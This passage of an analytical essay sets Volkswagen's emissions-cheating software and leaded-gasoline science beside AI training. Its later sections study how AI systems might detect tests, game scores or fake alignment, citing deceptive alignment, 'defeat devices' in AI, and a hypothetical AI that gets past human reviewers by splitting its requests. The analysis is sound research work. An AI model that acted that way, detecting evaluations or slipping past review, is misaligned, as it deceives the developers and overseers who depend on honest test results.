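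The funding arrangement would have favored the same answer even if everyone had been honest. General Motors invited Henderson to study tetraethyl lead, but he refused because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow. Kehoe accepted similar work and became the country's leading authority. This resembles industrial selection, although Kehoe was not an established lead researcher whose methods the company liked. He developed his views while the company was paying him, so motivated reasoning is at least as good an explanation. His response to the Mexican tableware fits that explanation well. A dishonest scientist would have had little reason to test the dishes, and an open-minded one should have wondered whether the villagers were eating lead from them.

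### Evidence that could settle the question

The documents show that executives knew tetraethyl lead could kill people who handled it in concentrated form. To show that they also knew it was harming the public at low doses, historians would need evidence such as an internal estimate of the harm to children, or an unfavorable result that the laboratory did not publish. Kehoe's notebooks could be useful if they showed that he repeated or discarded high readings from supposedly unexposed people. A letter from Ethyl refusing to pay for a study of children because it would probably find harm would be strong evidence of willful blindness. Sincere belief would be more likely if the files showed the same confidence in private as in public, and spending on studies that could have gone badly for the company.

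Nedrelow found that Kehoe warned mostly in private that lead paint was dangerous to children, and publicly discouraged its use only after other doctors had recognized that it poisoned them. He was evidently capable of keeping quiet about a danger he believed in, but this does not show that he did so with leaded gasoline. Children who ate paint could take in enough lead to become obviously ill, so he could have believed in that danger and still thought that the amounts in city air were harmless.

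The date of any such document would also matter. In 1926 someone at Ethyl could cite a government committee that had found no reason for a ban. After 1965 the company had to explain why Patterson's figures did not undermine its idea of a normal level. Americans were also burning far more leaded gasoline by then, and the lead used in it exceeded 270,000 tons a year by the early 1970s. Kehoe nevertheless testified in 1966 that there was better evidence than ever that leaded gasoline was not a present hazard. Private letters about Patterson's paper that he or his employers wrote that year would probably show more about what they believed than anything from the 1920s.

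## How Volkswagen came to cheat, and whether its rivals did too

Investigators of Volkswagen had emails, presentations, recovered files that employees had tried to delete, and interviews with hundreds of witnesses, whereas historians of leaded gasoline have to guess at much of what executives privately believed. When Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, it accepted a summary of this evidence, the Statement of Facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The summary gives a fairly clear picture of the engineers and their supervisors, but it does not cover the company's top board.

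### Three accounts of the cheating

Michael Horn, who headed Volkswagen's American business, gave Congress the first account on October 8, 2015, three weeks after the EPA publicly accused the company. "This was a couple of software engineers who put this in for whatever reason," he said, according to Auto Publishers' *Volkswagen CEO Michael Horn Blows Sad Song to Congress* (2015). The Washington Times (2015) reported that he repeatedly denied that the company had decided to cheat. Members of Congress asked him how the cheating could have gone on for at least five years before senior managers noticed.

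The same month, Paul Kedrosky applied Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance to engine software, suggesting in the New Yorker that Volkswagen may have come to cheat without anyone choosing to. In a passage quoted by The Society Pages, he imagined engineers writing a few lines of code to improve the engine's performance, then adding more to "detect this, change that, optimize something else". Each version would have looked like a slight improvement on the last. He also thought that software makes rules feel arbitrary, just as downloading music once felt less like theft than stealing a CD did. Kedrosky wrote before most of the evidence was public and offered his account as a possibility. Cole (2015), in *Columnist*, objected that other carmakers had faced the same rules and probably obeyed them. He thought Volkswagen had wanted to save the cost of a tank of urea, a chemical that helps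 to clean diesel exhaust.

The third account comes from prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes a conspiracy of nearly ten years and announces charges against six executives and employees. According to prosecutors, the conspirators realized they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well, so they decided to cheat on the tests. An indictment is only an accusation, but the company admitted most of what prosecutors alleged.

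The documents should look different depending on which account is true. Rogue engineers would have hidden the software from their bosses. If the cheating developed gradually, nobody would have held a meeting to approve it, and few of the people involved would have thought of it as cheating. In a directed fraud, someone with authority would have known what the software did and told others to go ahead.

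### How the software recognized a test

In an official emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The schedule is the same every time, so a car's computer can learn to recognize it. In the main American city test, for example, a car covers about 3.6 miles in the first 505 seconds. The computer scientist Moritz Contag and his colleagues examined Volkswagen's engine software for *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it stored curves of distance against time. The software assumed that a test was under way as long as

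L(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ U(t)

where d(t) is the distance the car has covered t seconds after starting, and L(t) and U(t) are the lowest and highest distances that would fit the test at that moment. Suppose the limits after 505 seconds are 3.5 and 3.7 miles. A driver stuck in traffic might have covered 2 miles by then, and one on a highway 7 miles, so the software would conclude that neither was taking a test. An ordinary trip could stay within the limits for a while by chance, but it would usually leave them before long.

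During a test, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", after the dynamometer, the machine with the rollers, and met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road it switched to "street mode", which weakened the pollution controls. Volkswagen had practical reasons for this. The exhaust system of the 2.0-liter cars could not withstand long periods in dyno mode. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi made the 3.0-liter engine, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a solution of urea and water. Injecting less of it on the road let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and let drivers go further between services.

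### The software's origin at Audi

Volkswagen's engineers took the idea of a two-mode engine from Audi, which called its version of the software the "acoustic function". Jack Ewing, a reporter for The New York Times, described its history in *Faster, Higher, Farther* (2017). In 1999 Audi's engineers were trying to stop a 3.0-liter diesel engine from clattering. Injecting a little extra fuel made it quieter but pushed its emissions above the European limit, so they wrote software that recognized the official test and left out the extra fuel during it. Audi sold cars with this function in Europe from 2004 to 2008.

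This history supports Kedrosky in one respect. The software began as part of a solution to a real engineering problem unrelated to the American market, years before anyone at Volkswagen decided to use it there. The engineers could borrow a function that colleagues had already put on the road without getting caught. A company can reuse such a function for another purpose with much less thought than it took to write it.

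But the function already depended on cheating when it only made the engine quieter. If the noise reduction had been legal, Audi would have had no reason to turn it off during the test. The software's purpose gradually shifted from noise to nitrogen oxides, but it detected the test from the beginning. An Audi engineer would have known that the test did not measure the car customers drove, even if he told himself that he was only making the car more comfortable.

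### Warnings and approvals

On May 17, 2006, an engineer sent an email about the Audi software to colleagues developing the engine for the United States. He wrote that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to defeat the test cycle, and that it could "absolutely not be used" like this in the American project. The words "like this" leave it unclear whether he objected to cheating or only to a version that regulators would easily recognize. Either way, he and anyone who read his email understood what the software did.

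Other engineers objected that autumn, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, whom the Statement of Facts calls Supervisor B. At a meeting in about November 2006, employees explained to him what the software was for and how it worked. He decided to go ahead with it and told them, "in sum and substance", not to get caught. These may not have been his exact words, but it is hard to think of an innocent remark that people would summarize this way.

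His successor, Supervisor C, approved the project again after a contentious meeting on October 5, 2007, although he knew the cars could pass emissions tests only with the software. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California from an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

In 2012 parts of the exhaust systems began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in dyno mode on ordinary roads. In July they explained this to two more supervisors, and each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then changed the software so that cars would start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they used the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody steers a car on rollers. Some employees worried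 about extending the software this way and asked Supervisor A, who by then ran engine development for the whole company, to decide. He approved it in about April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that customers brought in for maintenance, and told regulators and owners that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

Horn's account does not fit this record. The engineers repeatedly told their supervisors about the cheating, and the supervisors made the decisions. Later in 2013, Supervisor A took charge of a group of about 10,000 employees. Employees of a Berlin engineering company, half owned by Volkswagen, also worked on the software. Horn may have believed what he told Congress, since he testified soon after the news broke and was repeating what others had told him. He could also have been right in a narrower sense if nobody on the top board approved the cheating.

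Kedrosky's account does better, though it doesn't explain the main decision. Some Volkswagen engineers knew the software broke the rules, argued about it and had a name for it, so cheating had not come to seem normal to them. Vaughan's idea is more useful for 2012 and 2013, when engineers treated the software as a cause of broken parts and tried to improve it. Reading the steering wheel was a small step from what the cars already did. Even then, some engineers hesitated and asked for permission, perhaps because they were uneasy or wanted someone else to take the blame.

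The prosecutors' account fits best because the record contains the kind of approvals it requires. But the fraud looks more like a decision that several managers made in turn than a single plan, and honesty would have had worse consequences for each manager than for the one before. In 2006 Supervisor B could have stopped the software by accepting a delayed or more expensive car. By October 2007 Volkswagen was preparing to launch the car and had begun to promote it. When Supervisor A learned of the software in 2012, customers had been driving the cars for years, and ending the deception would have meant admitting a crime to the regulators. Such incentives can keep a fraud going after the people who started it have left, but each new manager still has to learn the truth and choose to hide it.

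There are reasons for caution about the Statement of Facts. Volkswagen accepted it to settle a criminal case, and the individuals it describes had no chance to challenge it in court. In 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer suggested that they check their files before an order to preserve them took effect. The company later recovered many of the documents, but probably not all. Still, Volkswagen had little reason to invent a meeting at which one of its managers told staff not to get caught.

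### How road tests exposed the difference

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap without knowing about the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The group hoped to show that carmakers could meet strict limits in normal driving and that Europe could therefore demand the same. In 2013 the researchers put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on highways, in California cities and up a mountain road. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

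On these roads, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, Representative David McKinley of West Virginia told a U.S. House hearing. The BMW stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it when climbing. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers tested them in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

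Testing the same two cars in the laboratory and on the road made a faulty part an unlikely explanation, since a broken catalyst would have raised the laboratory readings too. The BMW's results made it less likely that the roads or the equipment were to blame. But with only three cars, the researchers couldn't tell how common the problem was, and they couldn't determine its cause from their measurements. A car's emission controls might work poorly at high speed, for example, even if it had no software designed to recognize a test.

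Volkswagen used this uncertainty for more than a year. After employees learned of the results in March 2014, a group of engineers drew up answers for the regulators, and the supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On April 28 the group gave one of the supervisors a presentation that included the fines the company could face. In October employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical problems might explain the readings. That December the company announced a recall of nearly 500,000 cars, partly to fix the problem, but the regulator tested repaired cars and found their emissions still far above the limit.

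The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting in California that still concealed the software. At the meeting an employee disobeyed and explained that the cars controlled their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device in the 2.0-liter cars two weeks later. On November 2 it still denied having installed forbidden software in the 3.0-liter engines, but on November 19 Audi conceded that one function met the legal definition of a defeat device. By then nobody could plausibly have thought the regulators didn't care, so gradual drift is a very poor explanation for the concealment.

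### What the board knew

The Statement of Facts defines "supervisors" as senior employees below the management board of Volkswagen AG, the parent company. One of the men the U.S. Department of Justice charged had sat on the management board of the Volkswagen brand, a separate and lower body. The plea therefore doesn't establish whether the parent company's board knew about the software. The company had an obvious interest in an account that blamed no one on that board.

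Most of the argument about the board concerns Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive until the scandal forced him out. In 2016 Volkswagen disclosed that his weekend papers in May 2014 had included a memo about the West Virginia study, but said there was no record of whether he had read it. In 2021 the company concluded that he had breached his duty of care by failing to investigate fully and promptly after a meeting about the American problem on July 27, 2015. Such a failure could be carelessness, or willful blindness if he strongly suspected what he would find. Winterkorn has denied any criminal responsibility.

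A court in Braunschweig, Germany, began trying him in September 2024, but he had an accident after a few days in court. The court has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial, and it is unclear whether it will resume, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* reported in November 2026.

In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the same court found four other former managers guilty of fraud. It sentenced two to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. The four see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (2026). Their convictions are therefore not final, and the two sentenced to prison will probably not begin their terms for some time.

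Two more trials began in November 2025 and April 2026. A fourth was due to open on November 2, 2026, but one of the three defendants did not appear, so the court postponed reading the charges. Prosecutors had accused eleven people in that case but dropped the charges against eight of them in return for payments. Knauth (2026), in *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, reported that the fifth and last of the large trials opened on November 24 with six defendants. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the illegal software and failed to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars that contained it. Four trials are now running, and the court has set dates for the last one until December 2028.

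These trials could show how high in the company people knew about the cheating, but perhaps not reliably. Witnesses are recalling meetings from up to twenty years ago, and many have reasons to blame someone else. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that Braunschweig prosecutors have opened 34 cases over alleged false testimony.

A Munich court has convicted a more senior figure, former Audi chief executive Rupert Stadler, though for a lesser part in the affair. He confessed in 2023 that he had let sales of diesel cars in Europe continue after the scandal broke, although he realized that the cars might contain illegal software. Under German law, foreseeing a possible result and accepting it counts as a weak form of intent. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, this is closer to recklessness than to an aim to deceive. The conviction also reveals little about what Stadler knew before September 2015.

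### What other carmakers did

Cole assumed that Volkswagen's rivals had probably followed the rules. The BMW's results suggest that some of them had in the United States, but others had not. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy over the emissions of more than 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The owner of Mercedes-Benz agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims about undisclosed software, without admitting that it had broken the law. The method was older than the Volkswagen project. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled claims that their software had let about 1.3 million engines pollute more on the highway than in the test. An engineer who worked on diesel emissions in 2006 almost certainly knew that American regulators objected to such software.

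High emissions on the road were normal in Europe. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation combined road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars and found that their emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. After the scandal the British government tested 37 popular diesel models. The newest ones averaged about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. Yet the government found no sign that manufacturers outside the Volkswagen group had used software like Volkswagen's.

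Many of these cars had emission controls that depended on air temperature. A diesel engine can produce less nitrogen oxide by sending some of its exhaust back through the cylinders, but in cold weather this may leave deposits that clog its valves. Carmakers therefore reduced the flow of recirculated exhaust outside a temperature range known as a thermal window. The official European test was run at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, so a car with a window from 15 to 33 degrees would have its controls fully on in the laboratory and partly off for much of a German winter.

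Such a car can pass a test without detecting it. Its engineers could have chosen the temperature window honestly, to protect the engine, or picked the narrowest range that would pass. They might also have adjusted the engine until it passed at laboratory temperatures and never checked what it did in the cold, which would be a good example of selection. The emissions readings look the same in all three cases.

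Contag and his colleagues found that a Fiat 500X reduced its exhaust cleaning about 27 minutes after the engine started, while the official test lasted about 20 minutes. A timer is harder to explain innocently than a reduction in cold weather, because cold air can damage an engine but running for 27 minutes poses no obvious risk to it. German authorities considered the software illegal, but Italian authorities disagreed.

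Carmakers also took lawful advantage of leeway in the test rules. For example, they could test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, and with a fully charged battery so that the engine did not have to recharge it. Such choices mattered most for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. The gap widened gradually and across the industry, as one would expect if many engineers had each found small advantages and copied those of their rivals. This pattern fits Kedrosky's description much better than Volkswagen's software does.

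### Which of these methods were illegal

The European Court of Justice has taken a strict view of thermal windows. In December 2020 it ruled that a carmaker cannot justify a defeat device by saying that it prevents clogging or slows the aging of the engine, because the device has to protect against sudden and exceptional damage. In July 2022 the court considered a window of 15 to 33 degrees and ruled that even a genuine need to protect the engine would not make the window legal if it reduced the emission controls for most of the year. That window was part of the update that Volkswagen had issued to replace its original software, and the German authorities had approved the update.

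Neither ruling depended on what the engineers were thinking, but German courts did consider this when buyers asked for their money back. In May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Volkswagen had intentionally harmed its customers in an immoral way by deceiving the authorities. It had to take back a car and refund the price, less an amount for use. In January 2021 the same court declined to treat a Mercedes with a thermal window the same way. Because the window worked identically on the test rollers and on the road, the buyer needed evidence beyond its presence that anyone knew it was illegal.

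After another European ruling, the German court decided in June 2023 that buyers could claim between 5 and 15 percent of the price if a carmaker had negligently installed an illegal device. The courts then had two remedies for cars with similar emissions, and the larger one required proof of intent. The judges found that a thermal window is much weaker evidence of deceit than software that recognizes a test, but they did not find that the engineers at Mercedes were innocent.

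### How much of the pollution needed a plan

Nearly all the excess emissions from Volkswagen's American cars depended on deliberate cheating. The company could not have sold the cars without the software, and supervisors knew this when they approved it. But these cars caused only a small part of the worldwide harm. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that excess emissions from the cars sold between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. A 2017 European study by Jan Eiof Jonson and colleagues attributed about 5,000 early deaths a year to emissions above the limits from all diesel cars.

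Europe therefore matters much more to the total, but the share of its excess emissions due to software that recognized a test depends on how one counts. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated in 2016 that 29 million diesel cars in Europe emitted more than three times the limit when driven on the road. Volkswagen said that about 8.5 million of its cars in the European Union had the software. If all of those cars were among the 29 million and polluted about as much as the rest, the software would account for about 29 percent of the excess. This estimate is rough because the two counts do not cover exactly the same years.

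If Volkswagen had never used the software in Europe, the air might have been only slightly cleaner. The company could have sold cars with thermal windows, as its rivals did, and those cars would probably have emitted similar amounts. By this measure, test recognition was responsible for much less than 29 percent, because Volkswagen had a simpler method available that attracted less suspicion.

The thermal windows themselves may or may not count as part of a plan. An invented example shows how much could depend on them. Suppose a car emits 150 milligrams per kilometer on the road with its controls fully on, which is more than the limit of 80 because real driving is harder on the engine than the test. In cold weather, with the controls reduced, it emits 600. If 60 percent of its driving takes place in the cold, its average is

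0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 600 = 420

or 340 above the limit. Without the window the car would exceed the limit by only 70, so the window causes 270 of the 340, or about 79 percent. The remaining 21 percent comes from an undemanding test and would not require anyone at the company to deceive the regulators.

Somebody chose the temperatures at which each window began and ended, but that does not show why they chose them. A carmaker that acted in good faith should have test results showing that its engines suffered damage just below the window's lower limit. If the files instead show that engineers started from the laboratory temperature and set the limits around it, the window was probably designed for the test. If the files contain no measurements in the cold at all, that would suggest that the carmaker either avoided finding out whether cold damaged its engines or never considered the question.

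## What each answer would mean for trained AI systems

People who compare AI systems with Volkswagen or the cigarette companies draw different lessons. Some think that rewarding good readings is enough to produce false ones, so any system trained on scores is at risk. Others think the cheating depended on people who understood the tests, which would make these cases a poor guide to AI systems that lack that understanding. A third view is that selection can itself produce something that understands and plans, as evolution produced people. Which view is right matters in practice because tampering that grows out of lucky accidents should show up early and often, while planned tampering might appear suddenly and fully formed.

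### Selection without malice

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the US government thought it was rewarding clean cars when it was rewarding cars that passed a test. Developers can make the same mistake by rewarding an AI system for answers that people judge to be true, which also rewards false answers that people believe. Hendrycks compared this with deception in nature, which he wrote "is the result of natural selection, not malice". His examples were a pit viper that looks like a vine and the killdeer, a bird that draws predators away from its nest by pretending to be injured.

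The usual AI example is the robot hand that blocked the camera's view of a ball. Peter Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2023) also compares it with Volkswagen. But the hand did the same thing every time, whereas Volkswagen's cars changed their behavior during tests. The robot hand is therefore evidence that selection can produce a false reading, but not that it can produce a system that detects tests.

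A computer simulation provides better evidence of that. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how, in 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to keep simulated organisms, short programs that copy themselves with random errors, from copying too fast. After each mutation he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Eventually the population evolved to detect the test environment, stop copying there, and start again once outside. Ofria made the test harder to detect, but programs then evolved that copied quickly only some of the time, so some passed by luck. In the end he had to watch for fast copying in the main simulation and stop it there. The programs were far too simple to understand what a test was, and nobody had written them to evade one.

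Paul Christiano described how this might happen to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this won't show whether Bob should vote for her. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected measurements to drift away from what they were meant to track. Police forces, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. He thought the result would, for a while, look much like companies lobbying against the public interest.

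*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of AI systems that design their successors. If both real ability and skill at deception help a system to reproduce, evolution increases both. Judging the systems by objective criteria instead of human opinion could remove the pressure to deceive human judges, though the systems might still exploit flaws in the criteria. The model treats ability and skill at deception as independent, but a more capable system would probably also be better at deceiving people.

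### How quickly a rare habit can spread

A simple calculation shows how selection could make tampering common. Suppose a model either tampers with its score or does the task honestly. It has a numerical preference for each, θ_T for tampering and θ_H for honest work, and a standard formula called softmax turns the preferences into a probability of tampering:

p = exp(θ_T) / (exp(θ_T) + exp(θ_H))

The odds of tampering, p / (1 − p), then equal exp(θ_T − θ_H). Suppose each training update raises each preference by the reward that the behavior earns, multiplied by a step size, η. If tampering earns Δ more reward than honest work, the difference between the preferences grows by ηΔ, so each update multiplies the odds by exp(ηΔ). After n updates,

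odds = starting odds × exp(nηΔ)

If the model initially tampers once in 1,000 attempts, the starting odds of tampering are 1 to 999. With Δ = 0.3 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies those odds by exp(0.03), or about 1.03. The model tampers in half of its attempts once exp(0.03n) reaches 999, where n is the number of updates. This takes ln(999) / 0.03, or about 230 updates.

| Updates | Share of attempts that tamper |
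|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 77 | 1% |
| 157 | 10% |
| 230 | 50% |
| 303 | 90% |
| 383 | 99% |

After 77 updates, tampering would be ten times as common as at the start, but a developer who looked at 20 attempts would have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing any.

Biologists use nearly the same mathematics. Their replicator equation describes a population in which type i has a share p_i and reproduces at a rate r_i, while the average rate is R:

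rate of change of p_i = p_i × (r_i − R)

Types that do better than average become more common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this equation can describe either biological reproduction or what certain learning rules do when their steps are very small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes a training method based on the multiplying rule used above. For such methods, the comparison between training and natural selection is mathematically exact.

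*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the plainest form of gradient training resembles the replicator equation but does not quite match it. The change in a preference also depends on how often the model already acts on it, so rare behaviors grow very slowly. With the same numbers, tampering would need about 16,900 updates to make up half of the model's behavior. If tampering started at one attempt in a million, it would need about 460 updates under the multiplying rule and about 17 million under the plain method. The figure of 230 is therefore a poor guide to how long a real system would take.

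Honest behavior early in training can also be misleading. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a simulated model can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly, while cheating works on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to work honestly and appears well trained, but it turns to cheating later if training goes on for long enough.

The formula also cannot raise odds of zero, because it only multiplies them. Training reinforces only what the model tries. If each update uses 128 attempts and the model would try a particular trick once in a million attempts, the chance that it tries the trick at least once in 230 updates is about 3 percent.

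Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general version of this limit. They show that training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, it reduces to

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, ω is how much more or less likely the update makes that attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. A trait can spread just because it often accompanies success, even if the reward ignores it. If a tenth of attempts show some trait and an update makes those attempts 5 percent more likely on average, the trait's share rises from 10 to 10.5 percent. But if no attempt shows the trait, it "cannot increase or decrease". A planner does not have this limitation, since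 it can work out that a trick will succeed before anyone has tried it.

### Ferrara's defeat devices

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, wants AI researchers to borrow the term "defeat device" from emissions law. As proposed by Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, the term covers any AI system with three elements:

- a discriminator, meaning some property of the input that differs between testing and ordinary use
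- a concealed swap, meaning that the system behaves differently depending on that property and nobody has declared this
- a gap, meaning that the system scores better in testing than in use

The definition of a defeat device does not require intent. Ferrara calls a device engineered if somebody installed it and emergent if it arose in training. One of his engineered cases is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test has no defeat device, since it conceals nothing.

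The definition gives some surprising results when applied to the cases in this history.

| Case | What differs between test and use | What changes as a result | Defeat device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Speed, distance and steering | Pollution controls weaken | Yes |
| Undeclared thermal window | Air temperature | Pollution controls weaken | Yes |
| Ventilated cigarette | Whether lips or fingers cover the holes | Smoke gets stronger | Arguably |
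| Robot hand | Nothing relevant | Nothing | No |
| Leaded gasoline | Nothing relevant | Nothing | No |

Ferrara writes of a discriminator that detects testing, but his formal condition requires only that some property be more common in one setting than in the other. A thermal window and a ring of air holes can meet this condition, though neither detects a test in the ordinary sense. This makes the definition useful to a regulator who cannot establish what anyone intended, but it also makes it too broad. A program that reads print well and handwriting badly would meet all three conditions if its makers tested it only on print and did not mention the problem, though it may simply be bad at handwriting. Ferrara means to exclude ordinary failures on unfamiliar input because, he argues, no property of the input triggers them. But handwriting is such a property, so it is hard to see how the definition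 excludes this case.

Ferrara collected 30 examples and classified 19 as emergent. He chose them to illustrate different categories, so the count isn't evidence that most AI defeat devices arise by themselves. He suggests three ways they could: models learn about tests and deception from the text they train on, training on human ratings rewards whatever pleases the raters, and developers build on the models that do best on public benchmarks. Ferrara compares the result to camouflage, which protects animals that do not know they are hiding. He calls this an analogy and treats natural emergence as a working hypothesis, partly because critics have questioned how much the main experiments depended on what the researchers told the models.

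### People who understood the test

The opposing argument starts from the fact that selection can keep only behaviour that something else has produced. At Audi, engineers who knew the official driving schedule produced it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) found that when software had undermined a test, "the impulse for deception most often came from humans". Some smartphones, for example, run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because HP had programmed a software update to take effect after several months. Even Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Volkswagen among examples of deception by "strategically minded agents", a phrase that describes engineers better than it describes a robot hand.

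The argument is strongest for cheats with several parts that do nothing on their own. Suppose a cheat needs four parts, and random changes produce each part once in 100 attempts. If the parts are useless separately, all four have to appear together, which happens about once in 100 million attempts. An engineer who understands the test can write all four. But if each part improves the score by itself, selection can keep each one as it appears, and the whole cheat takes about 400 attempts.

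On this view, the company cases are mainly a warning about people. If an AI company's staff prepared a special version of a model for a test, as Meta did for LMArena, they would be acting much more like Volkswagen's engineers than the robot hand did. The cases would also be a reasonable guide to AI systems that understand tests as well as those engineers did. We could learn little from them about simpler systems, which might still tamper, but for reasons the companies' history could not explain.

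Ofria's simulation counts against the claim that recognizing a test requires understanding it. Defenders of that claim can reply that his programs had a great many generations to find the cheat, whereas a carmaker tries only a few designs. This explains well why Volkswagen needed engineers who understood the test. It is less reassuring about AI, because training can involve millions of attempts, which makes it more like the simulation than the carmaker. Whether training finds a cheat without such understanding then depends largely on whether the small steps towards it improve the score.

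### Training that produces a planner

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a way to combine the two views. Training searches for parameters that score well. On varied and difficult tasks, the best parameters may make the model run its own search, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best serves some objective. Evolution did something like this when it produced humans, who plan for many things besides having children. Similarly, a trained model's objective might differ from the one its developers rewarded.

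Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about a model that cares about its objective beyond the current round of training, understands that low scores would lead training to change it, and expects training to end eventually. Such a model would have a reason to score well for now and pursue its own objective later, which they called deceptive alignment. This would meet the usual standard for deliberate deception if the model really had beliefs and aims.

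The limit on selection would then help the planner. Training cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears, but it cannot directly discourage one either, as Soubki and colleagues found. If a model never tampers during training, developers have no tampering to penalize. Geodesic makes a related point with a simulation in which a well-meaning way of thinking and a harmful one lead to the same actions during training but different actions when circumstances change. Both earn the same reward during training, so whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, and a developer who watches only the actions cannot tell them apart.

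Christiano raised a similar concern in the second half of *What failure looks like*. He thought that trial and error might find systems that seek influence, and that these would score well because a good score is a way to gain influence. The trial and error could be gradient training or engineers adjusting an automated company. He did not know how common such systems would be. He was somewhat reassured that training improves a model gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

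Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a planner could come to deceive without having practiced deception. He imagined an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to suppress deceptive thoughts, so it never asks how to avoid human review. It notices that long instructions lead to delays and tries to find out why, not knowing that people are checking them. When its thoughts about the delays keep breaking off, it translates the situation into an abstract network, a method that has helped with other problems. There it finds that it can avoid the delays by sending a dozen or so small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the reviewers, though none of the steps looked deceptive.

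Soares admitted that the story was fanciful and did not expect real systems to think this way. He argued that general skills, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle, can develop slowly and harmlessly, and then combine to let a system deceive someone the first time deception is useful. Developers could not remove those skills without making the system much less capable. Something similar can happen with human engineers. Carmakers hire people who are good at getting around obstacles, and an engineer under pressure may see an emissions test as another obstacle.

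It is less clear why training would favor a planner over many simple habits. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to suggest that varied training tasks could do this. Suppose a system trains on 50 kinds of task, each with a different flaw in its scoring. A habit of covering the camera might help with only one. A habit of working out how the grader scores could help with all 50, so training might reinforce it 50 times as often. The model assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage and carries over well between tasks, and neither assumption is certain. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), competing AI agents did come to treat deception as a deliberate strategy.

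Others consider the danger remote. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a model is very unlikely to develop long-term goals and awareness of being in training during its initial training. Wheaton also thinks it unlikely that both would develop in later training before the model adopted its developers' goals. A model that already shared those goals would have no reason to deceive its developers when it learned it was being trained. This is a good reason not to treat deceptive alignment as inevitable, but a figure below 1 percent seems too confident. Some recent models can already tell when people are testing them, though that alone does not give them long-term goals.

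### Why no company is a clean test

It is hard to use the companies as evidence for any of the three views, because every company employed people who could plan. Finding out what selection can do alone would require companies in which nobody could understand the product or the measurement, and no such company exists. Once employees notice what an accidental design does and decide to keep it, both sales and planning help keep it in use, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

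Missing documents do not solve this problem, because an engineer could have chosen a thermal window to pass the test without writing that down. Even the slowly widening gap in carbon dioxide emissions, which looks more like selection, could have come from people who had studied the test rules.
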